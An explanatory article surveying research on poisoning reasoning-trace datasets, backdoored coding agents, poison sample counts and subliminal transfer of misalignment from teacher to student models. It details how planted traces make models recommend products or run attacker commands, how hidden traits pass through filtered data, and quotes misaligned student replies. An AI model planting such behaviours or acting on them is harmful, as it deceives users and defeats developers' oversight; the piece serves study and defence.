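| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 78.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| After clean training | 88.2% | 51.0% | 30.0% |
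| After poisoned training, VPN recommendation | 88.2% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| After poisoned training, false claim about VPNs | 88.2% | 45.5% | 33.3% |

The clean model matches the model with the VPN recommendation on two benchmarks and differs by one problem out of 30 on the third, AIME 2024. The match is partly luck, because Yu and colleagues used their own training settings and reported the median of five evaluations. Still, there is no sign in these results that the poison itself improved performance.

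The model with the false claim improved by only 6.1 points on GPQA, although the paper describes gains of 10 to 15 points on all three benchmarks for both attacks. It answered 11 fewer of the 198 questions correctly than the model with the recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other results also suggest that the higher benchmark scores come from the reasoning data. When Chaudhari and colleagues raised the share of altered traces, scores stayed about the same, and they call the poison's effect on scores marginal. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Foerster and colleagues used scored 84.0% on MATH-500 before training and 89.0% after clean training, and its poisoned versions scored between 87.2% and 90.8%.

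A developer who tests a model before and after training would still see a large gain and no warning of the attack. But a clean copy of the dataset would provide the same gain, so benchmark scores give nobody a reason to choose the poisoned copy, and an attacker would need some other way to attract users. Benchmark scores also give no reason to train small models on the dataset, because it lowered the scores of the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

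### The target subject was in the traces

Chaudhari and colleagues describe the target task as absent from training, which is true of the questions. In the VPN experiment, the altered examples all ask about chemistry, so someone who reads only the questions and answers will find nothing about online privacy.

The traces contain text about privacy because the planted material came from a model answering privacy questions. With the appending method, this text includes a user's concern, such as how to protect medical data on a phone, and the reasoning that leads to a reply that includes the VPN. The model learns to reproduce the whole trace, so while training on a chemistry problem, it also learns to recommend the VPN in response to a privacy concern.

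The model therefore needs to make a narrower generalization than the paper's language of transfer between unrelated tasks suggests. It has to repeat an association between privacy and a product when the privacy concern appears in the user's question instead of in its own trace, without having to infer a view about VPNs from chemistry. This is still a security problem, because the traces are the part of the dataset that people are least likely to read.

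Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, offer a possible mechanism. They trained language models on short texts that used a word in a surprising place, such as a passage associating joy with the color vermilion. After training on this passage, a model also described sand and polluted water as vermilion. The effect was strong if the model had given the word a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in that passage before training, and weak otherwise. A product name in a chemistry derivation would usually be very unexpected.

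The word spread much less to other themes, such as questions about countries or jobs. If planted traces work similarly, a passage about privacy should mainly affect answers about privacy. That would also fit the results of the two chemistry attacks, which scored 0% on other subjects. The amount of exposure is similar too, since Sun and colleagues showed the model each text 20 to 40 times, and ten altered traces seen three times each make 30 exposures, although those traces were all different.

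In a stricter kind of indirect poisoning, the target material appears nowhere in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts without including either in the training text. They used optimization to find other text that had this effect, and this text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't need this optimization because they could write the target behavior into the traces.

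Attackers more commonly put the planted content in the answers. *PoisonForge*, a 2026 benchmark for such attacks, uses a similar number of poisoned examples, adding about ten pairs of instructions and responses, or 1% of the data. These pairs come from the target task, so the attacker's content is visible in the responses.

The ten pairs contain roughly 3,000 tokens in total. An average example in s1K-1.1 has about 7,000 tokens (nearly 30,000 characters), most of them reasoning, so one long trace could hold more planted text than all ten pairs. Long traces could plausibly carry more hidden behavior than short answers for this reason, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not vary the amount of planted text per trace, so they don't show whether the extra space matters.

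### Why these answers changed

The most important difference from the diverted-problem attack is probably what the training data contained about the target questions. Foerster and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of problems they had altered, so every altered example trained it to answer a target question correctly despite a diverted trace.

The VPN attack contains no such reward because no training question is about privacy. Its altered examples teach the model to give a chemistry answer after a trace that mentions a VPN, but only when the question is about chemistry. In the 990 clean examples, the answers agree with the traces. When a user asks about privacy, the model can write a trace that recommends the VPN and then summarize it, as it has learned to do with other traces. The diverted-problem experiment supports this explanation, since most answers followed the planted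 reasoning for the one link where the researchers had also changed the training answers.

The kind of answer also matters. A privacy question has many acceptable answers, most of which can include a VPN recommendation without contradiction, whereas a remainder after division has one correct value that the model could often find again in a few lines. The scoring adds to this difference, because the VPN experiment counted a mention of the product as a success, while the remainder experiment required an answer recognizably about the wrong problem.

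Nobody has tested whether the model recommends the VPN because of what it wrote in its trace. It might recommend the product even if it wrote no trace. One could replace its trace with one from a clean model and see whether the recommendation disappears. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a similar test on three ordinary reasoning models, which inserted a hint into the trace and measured how often an expected item then dropped out of the answer, over 100 responses to each of 50 questions. The paper concludes that traces influence answers, which makes it plausible that they do so in poisoned models too.

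### Competition with existing knowledge

The clean answers cannot explain everything, because the diverted-problem attack was also less effective at changing the traces. With 30 altered examples, it diverted none of the traces, whereas ten examples were enough to plant an invented textbook in a smaller model. This is probably because the false equivalence between two mathematical sequences contradicted what the model had already learned, while the invented book did not.

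Chaudhari and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Using the same ten chemistry problems and model, they succeeded 79% of the time with the textbook and 43% with the false claim about aromatic molecules. For online privacy, they succeeded 69% of the time with the recommendation and 22% with the false claim. They suggest that the false claims compete with correct information from the model's original training.

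Slocum and colleagues provide independent support. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents for each of 24 false facts. Plausible claims, such as a golfer's decision not to join a rival tour, held up well when the researchers challenged them, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

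Attacks on traces seem to work less well the more the planted content conflicts with what the model already knows. This is an inference from experiments that differ in model, amount of poison, training method and scoring, and no one has tested it by planting claims of varying plausibility in the same traces. Even the two comparisons within Chaudhari and colleagues' paper changed the kind of behavior as well as its plausibility, and mentioning a product is easier than reasoning from a false premise.

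The wrong import doesn't fit the pattern well. A model trained on large amounts of code has seen the real library's name many times, yet it wrote the planted name 98% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to the predictable form of import statements and to the variety of programming examples they altered. The number of examples may also have helped. The poisoning rate was still 1%, but the model saw 200 altered traces instead of ten, which may be enough to override knowledge that ten could not.

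In Sun and colleagues' experiments on surprising words, the new word sometimes replaced answers that the model had previously given with high confidence. Prior knowledge may therefore protect a whole concept, such as what makes a molecule aromatic, better than it protects a single word.

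## Why datasets of about a thousand traces are attractive targets

The ten altered traces in the textbook attack made up 1% of s1K, but they would be only about 0.009% of a dataset of 114,000 examples. If a model learns planted behavior only when a large enough share of the data contains it, small datasets are much easier to poison than large ones. If the number of altered examples matters instead, a larger dataset offers little protection. People train on very small sets of traces because these sets work surprisingly well.

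### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

s1K dates from January 2025, when several groups were trying to reproduce the abilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest method that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. A Gemini model from Google wrote a trace and an answer for each question.

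The researchers then removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. Finally, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favoring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 subjects. They had already taken 384 of these from sources they trusted.

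Apart from formatting, the only property of a trace that affected its selection was its length, which the researchers used as a sign of difficulty. They did not require correct answers because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in s1K correct, and 63.0% in s1K-1.1. Even a clean copy of s1K therefore contains more than 460 apparent errors, so a wrong answer in this dataset is not a sign of tampering.

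Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven GPU-hours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. The researchers also trained the same model on 1,000 random examples and on the full collection:

| Training data | AIME24 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
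| s1K | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the full collection took 394 GPU-hours, and the resulting model solved one more of the 30 AIME24 problems than the model trained on s1K. Careful selection seems to have helped, since the s1K model solved four more AIME24 problems than the model trained on the random set. On MATH-500, though, training on the random set produced more than two-thirds of the improvement, which means much of the benefit there came from having a thousand long traces of any kind.

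A month later, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples, 817. It started from tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only those that R1 and other strong reasoning models often got wrong. The resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, while earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. That comparison is less informative than the one in the table, because LIMO's solutions were also chosen for their detail, while all the s1 datasets used traces from one teacher.

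### Drawing out ability the model already had

Both teams explain these results in roughly the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model's original training included large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on a thousand examples just activates the ability to reason that the model gained from it. Ye and colleagues say that the model must already have the relevant knowledge, and that the examples must show how to use it in a long, orderly solution.

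The 2026 results of Chaudhari and colleagues fit the first condition, since training on s1K helped their largest model but hurt the two smallest. The two smallest may have lacked the knowledge the traces were meant to draw out, or they may have been too small to handle such long reasoning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* treats s1 as an example of distillation, which is compatible with the hypothesis because the student could learn a way of working from Gemini and apply it to its own knowledge.

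A thousand examples don't bring out a model's full ability, however. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800,000 examples, solved 72.6% of the AIME24 problems. The teacher is part of the reason for that higher score. Of two other 32B models, each trained on about 17,000 examples, the one trained on traces from R1 scored 63.3% and the one trained on traces from an early version of QwQ scored 43.3%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match DeepSeek's result.

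The hypothesis concerns only reasoning ability. A small dataset can still teach a model something new, as the attack with the invented textbook shows.

### What ten traces amount to

Chaudhari and colleagues list monthly download counts for several trace datasets on Hugging Face as of January 2026. The last two columns below follow from the sizes:

| Dataset | Examples | Downloads per month | Ten traces as a share | Traces needed for 1% |
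|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 17,000 | 7,000 | 0.06% | 170 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 76,000 | 0.009% | 1,140 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 | 14,000 | 0.005% | 2,200 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 5.7 million | 12,000 | 0.0002% | 57,000 |

The sizes given here for OpenThoughts and OpenR1-Math come from the datasets' names. Chaudhari and colleagues give 228,000 and 450,000, about twice as many, probably because the site counts an example once for each subset it appears in.

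s1K has the fewest downloads of the five. An attacker who needed a 1% share would have to alter 114 times as many traces in OpenThoughts as in s1K, but could reach up to 38 times as many downloads. If ten altered traces worked equally well in both, OpenThoughts would be the better target. These counts are only a rough guide to either outcome. One person may download a dataset many times, and many people who download it never train a model on it. An attacker who uploads an altered copy under another name also doesn't get the original's audience.

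### Does the share matter, or the number?

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, training 72 models.

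The backdoor attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of ordinary instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and the amount of ordinary data made little difference. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

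A rough approximation helps explain this result. Suppose a developer goes through *N* examples *E* times, in batches of *B*, with a learning rate η. Each of the *k* altered examples pushes the model toward the planted behavior by an amount *g*, and each clean example pushes it away by an average of *c*. The total push is

$$\frac{\eta E}{B}\,\big[\,k\,g-(N-k)\,c\,\big]$$

If clean examples don't affect the planted behavior, *c* is zero and the behavior depends only on the number of altered examples and the number of passes. The dataset size *N* has no effect. If clean examples push against the behavior, it grows only when the ratio of altered to clean examples, *k*/(*N* − *k*), exceeds *c*/*g*. This is an approximation, because in real training the pushes shrink as the model learns.

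The fine-tuning experiment is close to the case where *c* is zero. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one that directly opposed the backdoor: a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The data they increased a hundredfold contained neither harmful requests nor the trigger, so there was little reason to expect any amount of it to weaken the backdoor.

Whether clean traces dilute planted ones probably depends on the behavior. Every trace is more or less verbose, so each clean trace would counteract a planted habit of verbosity, and the share of planted traces should matter. Any correct chemistry in the dataset would counteract a false claim about aromatic molecules. But almost nothing in a collection of mathematics problems would counteract a recommendation for a VPN, so adding another million problems might not weaken its effect much. The effect could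 fade in a broad dataset with many clean answers to questions about privacy.

The experiments on traces can't settle whether an attack's success depends on the share of altered traces or their number, because they changed both together or held the share fixed. For example, the textbook attack and the web-scraping attack both altered 1% of the traces. A direct test would keep the same ten altered traces and add clean ones until the dataset held 100,000. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test.

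The figure of 250 documents isn't a reliable estimate for traces either. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, while ten traces of the usual length in s1K-1.1 contain about 70,000. Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors with triggers, and they caution that more complex behavior might need more data. On the other hand, training from scratch uses each document about once, whereas developers often train on a small set of traces several times, and extra passes strengthened the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues.

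Whatever the answer to this question, a small dataset also makes it easier for an attacker to test poisoned traces before publishing them. Training on s1K takes seven GPU-hours, so an attacker could train a model on a poisoned copy, see whether the behavior appears, and revise the traces. Each test on the full 59,000 examples would take 56 times as many GPU-hours.

### A thousand traces can be read

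A small dataset is also easier to defend, because people can read all of it. At about 7,000 tokens per example, s1K-1.1 contains around 5 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 350 hours to read it, and ten people could finish in a week. At the same average length, OpenThoughts would take one person 20 years of full-time work, and OpenMathReasoning would take about a thousand years.

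At two minutes per trace, a reviewer could skim all of s1K in 33 hours. They should notice an appended advertisement, but would be much more likely to miss a rewritten trace or a library name with one wrong digit. Software can check traces faster, but it also flags clean ones by mistake.

A developer who distrusts the traces can also replace them. The s1K-1.1 team did roughly this when it kept the s1K questions and used R1 to write new traces. At $10 per million output tokens, rewriting 1,000 examples of 7,000 tokens each costs $70, while rewriting 5.7 million examples costs about $400,000. New traces remove anything a third party planted in the old ones, but they don't protect against a backdoor in the teacher.

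Small datasets are the easiest both to poison and to check. The attacker may still have the advantage, because people usually choose a thousand ready-made examples to save effort and are unlikely to spend weeks reading them.

### How an altered example travels

Trace datasets usually reuse questions from existing collections. s1K and LIMO both include problems from NuminaMath and past AIME competitions, and s1K also includes questions from more than a dozen other collections. An altered question in a popular source could therefore end up in several independently built datasets.

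Altered reasoning is less likely than altered questions to carry over from a source into a new dataset. s1 used Gemini to write new traces for every question it collected, so text planted in a source's solutions would not have been copied into s1K. LIMO collected official solutions where they existed, so existing text was more likely to be copied. A dataset that combines finished traces from earlier datasets is the most exposed.

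If someone merges a poisoned copy of s1K into OpenThoughts, the ten altered traces fall from 1% of the data to 0.0087%. That might make them harmless if the attack depends on the share of poisoned traces. But if it depends on their number, all ten remain, in a dataset that many more people use. Reformatting and shuffling the examples also makes it harder to compare the new file with the original s1K.

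Selecting a small dataset from a larger pool can remove traces that were altered beforehand. If 10 of 59,029 traces were altered and someone picked 1,000 at random, the chance that at least one altered trace survived would be about 16%. A rule that favors long traces would raise this chance if the attacker had appended text to the altered ones. An attacker therefore has good reason to alter the small dataset after selection, as Chaudhari and colleagues assume, rather than the original pool.

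Common precautions when merging datasets do little to catch poisoned traces. The s1 team removed duplicates and checked for overlap with its benchmarks, which protects the test scores. A trace that includes an advertisement before reaching its usual answer could pass both checks.

### Coding agents and real incidents

The consequences are more serious when the trained model can act, as coding agents do when they edit files and run commands on a user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning Microsoft published in November, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

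*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month with three of the same contributors, gives detailed results for checkpoints. The researchers planted backdoors in two open-weight reasoning models and tested them in three coding tools. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, the model issued a harmful command and the tool ran it. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on the poisoned examples made the models worse at programming, but a short stage of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost performance without removing the backdoor.

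In the poisoned examples, the model remarked on the trigger in its trace before issuing the command. When Syros and colleagues left these remarks out, the attack almost stopped working. This is some of the most direct evidence that a trace can carry a backdoor that the action alone does not. Relying on these remarks is also a weakness if the attacker has to publish the data, because anyone reading the traces would see the model discuss a trigger.

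That attacker, however, publishes only the finished model and controls every part of its training, including the later reinforcement learning and which parts of each example count toward the loss. Someone who uploads a dataset can't control what other people do with it. The 96.2% therefore shows what a malicious model publisher could achieve, but it is weak evidence of what ten altered examples in a public dataset would do to an agent. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chat models.

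As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a real attack through a poisoned trace dataset. Attackers do target the same developers by other means. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials for cloud services. The malicious part was ordinary software, which investigators can analyze and trace to a particular release. A model that recommends one product too often leaves much less to investigate, and its owner may never connect the behavior with ten examples in a file downloaded months earlier. Victims who find out may prefer not to disclose it, as Banerjee pointed out in August 2026 about sabotage in general, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

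## Misaligned teachers whose traces were filtered for correctness

Anyone with enough time could find the invented textbook in a poisoned copy of s1K, because its name is in the traces. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues tested traces in which a careful reader would find nothing wrong. Their teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or malicious answers to ordinary questions, but its traces were about mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that looked sound. A student trained on these traces also became misaligned.

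### From insecure code to grade-school mathematics

Cloud and colleagues made the teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary model on code with security flaws. A model trained only on insecure code may go on to endorse AI dominance or extremist politics in unrelated conversations, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. Cloud and colleagues then had the misaligned teacher write step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems.

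According to Analytics Vidhya's *Subliminal Learning*, a summary of the paper, a trace stayed in the dataset only if it had a correct answer, clean formatting and reasoning that a language model judged to be aligned. The cutoff for alignment was 78 on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepSeek's filters for R1's traces did not test for bad intent.

Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the student trained on the remaining traces gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Students trained on similar traces from aligned teachers did not. Fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safety training, so without those controls, training on mathematics might have explained the misaligned answers.

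Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) takes its title from one student model's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. A student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

Traits also passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers and through code. A student trained on number lists from a teacher instructed to love owls named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a neutral teacher's student. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning traces can carry a hidden trait, but it gives no reason to think that they carry it better than other text. Nature published the study in April 2026. The press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), notes that the mechanism is still unclear and that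 most of the traits were simple.

### Why imitation on one subject affects another

Cloud told Scientific American that when certain students learn to resemble a teacher in one way, they tend to become similar in other ways. The paper proves a version of this for a single small training step, if the teacher and student start from the same parameters.

A simplified form of the argument goes as follows. Let the teacher take one small step Δ_T away from the shared starting point, which gives it some trait. The student then imitates the teacher's outputs on inputs *x*, which can be about anything. Near the starting point, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)Δ_T, where the matrix *J*(*x*) describes how the output for *x* responds to a change in each parameter. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, it moves by

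$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves at least slightly toward the teacher unless the two already give the same outputs on every *x*. This is true even if *x* has no connection to the trait. If the teacher's step was in the direction that increased its misalignment fastest, the student's step also makes the student slightly more misaligned, even though it was trained only on arithmetic.

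The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. If they start from different ones, the student's *J*(*x*) differs from the teacher's, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

The proof covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no meaning and trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

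At each step, the researchers compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When the researchers removed the shared component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, yet the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. Very weak agreement was therefore enough to teach digit recognition, because it was present on most steps. Developers can use this removal as a defense only if they already know which trait to remove. A milder remedy, which penalizes early drift from the original model, lowered accuracy only to 49%.

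Language models are much harder to analyze, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible account of what the student learns. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifted the teacher's internal activations by a roughly constant amount, called a steering vector. Training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data almost eliminated the transfer, and undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of the trait. Blank and colleagues also found that a model's vector helped it predict number lists written by a biased copy of itself, but did not reliably help with lists from a different model. They tested preferences and moods, so it is still unclear whether misalignment learned from insecure code passes through traces in the same way.

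### When teacher and student have different bases

R1 and its Qwen and Llama students don't meet the condition, because R1 was trained from DeepSeek's own base model. If R1 had a misalignment that never showed in its text, the theory gives no reason to expect its students to inherit it.

In most experiments, behavior passed to students built on the same model as the teacher but not to students built on a different one. Brodsky reports that data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of that model but had no effect on a Qwen2.5 model. In the letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the matching student's accuracy rose by 16.8 points, while the Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

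But the condition isn't absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on number lists from teachers with a favorite animal and varied what the two models had in common. They counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
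|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, pretraining data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred between different models but was usually small. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities on their own text instead, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of that transfer came simply from the teacher giving animal names higher probabilities, even in text about other things. In one pair of different-sized Pythia models, almost no transfer from the smaller to the larger remained when the researchers left animal names out of the loss.

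Some apparent transfer between model families also comes from imperfect filtering. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) review a dispute over filtered answers to everyday instructions that passed a liking for a country or religion to unrelated models. Later readers found faint signs of the preference that the filters had missed. Transfer to an unrelated base model is therefore a warning that the data may contain signs a person could detect by reading it. Training an unrelated base model on the mathematics traces would also be informative, because an automated judge of alignment can miss such signs too.

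Pipelines are more worrying when the teacher and student share a base model, as they do when companies merge specialist copies of one base. If one specialist became misaligned, its traces could affect the merged student even if they were correct and looked harmless.

A teacher and student can also share a base model when the training data is public. DeepSeek's 32B student is a Qwen model, and traces it generated are in a public dataset. Anyone who trains the same Qwen base on those traces has a matching teacher, even though the reasoning style came from R1. The match may have to be close, since Brodsky notes that models from different checkpoints of the same family did not always pass traits on. An attacker could choose a popular open model as the base. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at FAR.AI who reviewed the study for Nature, described such an attack to Live Science, in which someone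 fine-tunes a model toward a hidden goal, publishes useful training data generated by that model, and waits for others to train the same base on it.

### The teacher sets the direction and the prompts set the amount

Askin and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how much misalignment passes to students. They made four misaligned teachers by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sports. Each student started as the original model. One set of students trained on the teachers' responses to 1,200 harmless prompts on a wide range of subjects, after a language model screened out misaligned responses. Another set trained on the teachers' responses to 7,500 problems from MATH, the competition mathematics benchmark.

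The researchers then tested everyone on medical and sports questions and counted a response as misaligned if it was harmful or untruthful but still coherent. The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%. These are the students' averages:

| How the student learned | Broad prompts | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
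| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Every student was less misaligned than its teacher. Training on text closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original model and the teacher when the prompts were broad, but only a quarter when they were mathematical, even though there were six times as many mathematical examples. Askin and colleagues describe the prompts as a gate that controls how much of the teacher's misalignment reaches the student.

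Some of the broad prompts' advantage may come from the visible content of the responses. The prompts included requests for advice, and slightly bad advice can pass an automated screen. Mathematics leaves less room for this, so 25.6% is the more relevant figure for filtered traces, though it comes from ordinary chat models writing solutions, not reasoning models writing long traces. The baseline is also the untrained model, so some of the rise could come from training on any mathematics. Training a student on an aligned teacher's solutions would show how much.

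In a further test, the student learned the teacher's probabilities on the benchmark's reference answers, which no misaligned model had written. It gave misaligned responses 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions. (The paper gives 31.8% elsewhere for what seems to be the same condition.) Using correct, benign text therefore doesn't protect the student in logit distillation, because the student still learns the teacher's probabilities for every token.

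The teacher also determined where the misalignment appeared. With Qwen3-14B, changing the teacher affected the students' misalignment rate much more than changing the model that wrote the responses. Students of a teacher trained on bad medical tutoring were misaligned on 52.8% of test questions when that teacher had written the responses, and on 51.7% when a model trained on bad sports summaries had written them. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates were 16.4% with its own responses and 12.8% with the medical model's.

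Screening did not help much during on-policy distillation either. The researchers discarded the student's misaligned responses before training on them, which removed 15 to 20% of the data. After the same three passes, the student was as misaligned as one trained without screening.

### Is it an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues raised a serious objection in June 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concerns low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small correction to them whose flexibility depends on a number called the rank. In symbols, each weight matrix *W*₀ becomes

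$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* is the rank and α sets the size of the correction. The method is popular because it needs much less memory than changing every parameter.

The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma students on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at higher ones, and then fell as the rank increased further. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

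The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. One student trained under a ChatGPT system prompt named wolves in 97.9% of responses when tested under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched off the low-rank correction at just the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, most of the effect disappeared. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behavior.

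Two later papers address the claim about rank. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. Feng and colleagues, who used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as Nief's group, attributed the rise and fall in transfer to training every rank at the same learning rate. Very low ranks need a much higher rate. When each rank had its own learning rate, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

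Full fine-tuning needed more data, but it also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different lists. Repeating a small set was not a substitute for more lists. High-rank students trained on 10,000 lists 40 times still showed a weaker preference for cats than those trained on 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student learns a simple change that explains the data, and a general preference for cats is simpler than memorizing thousands of lists. More varied data has a similar effect because it makes memorizing harder.

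This reply refutes the claim that the effect exists only in low-rank training. It is weaker evidence of how often the effect occurs in practice, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer. They also tested their students under the same default system prompt used in training, so their results don't answer the objection about context. A company that deploys a student under a new system prompt might see much less of the trait.

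The dispute also leaves open what happened with the mathematics traces. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method isn't public. Nief's, Feng's and Tang's groups studied simple preferences, mostly passed on through number lists. A list has perhaps ten numbers and a trace may have thousands of tokens, so the figure of 500,000 examples doesn't convert directly into a number of traces.

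### What a filter has to work with

The planted book and the misaligned teacher call for different defenses. A filter could in principle find any trace that recommends the book, because the recommendation is in the text, even if it is blended in smoothly. The misaligned teacher's mathematics traces may contain no such text. Each trace could have come from an aligned model, but the teacher makes certain choices more or less often across the dataset than an aligned model would.

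If an aligned model started 50% of its steps with "next" and its misaligned copy started 52% that way, no single trace would reveal the difference. Over 10,000 steps, the difference would be about four times what chance would normally produce, but a developer could notice it only by comparing the traces with an aligned copy's. Even then, there would be no bad trace to delete.

Tang and colleagues showed that number frequencies alone can carry a trait. They kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number at random from those frequencies. The new lists produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order and context of tokens also matter in those models and in OLMo.

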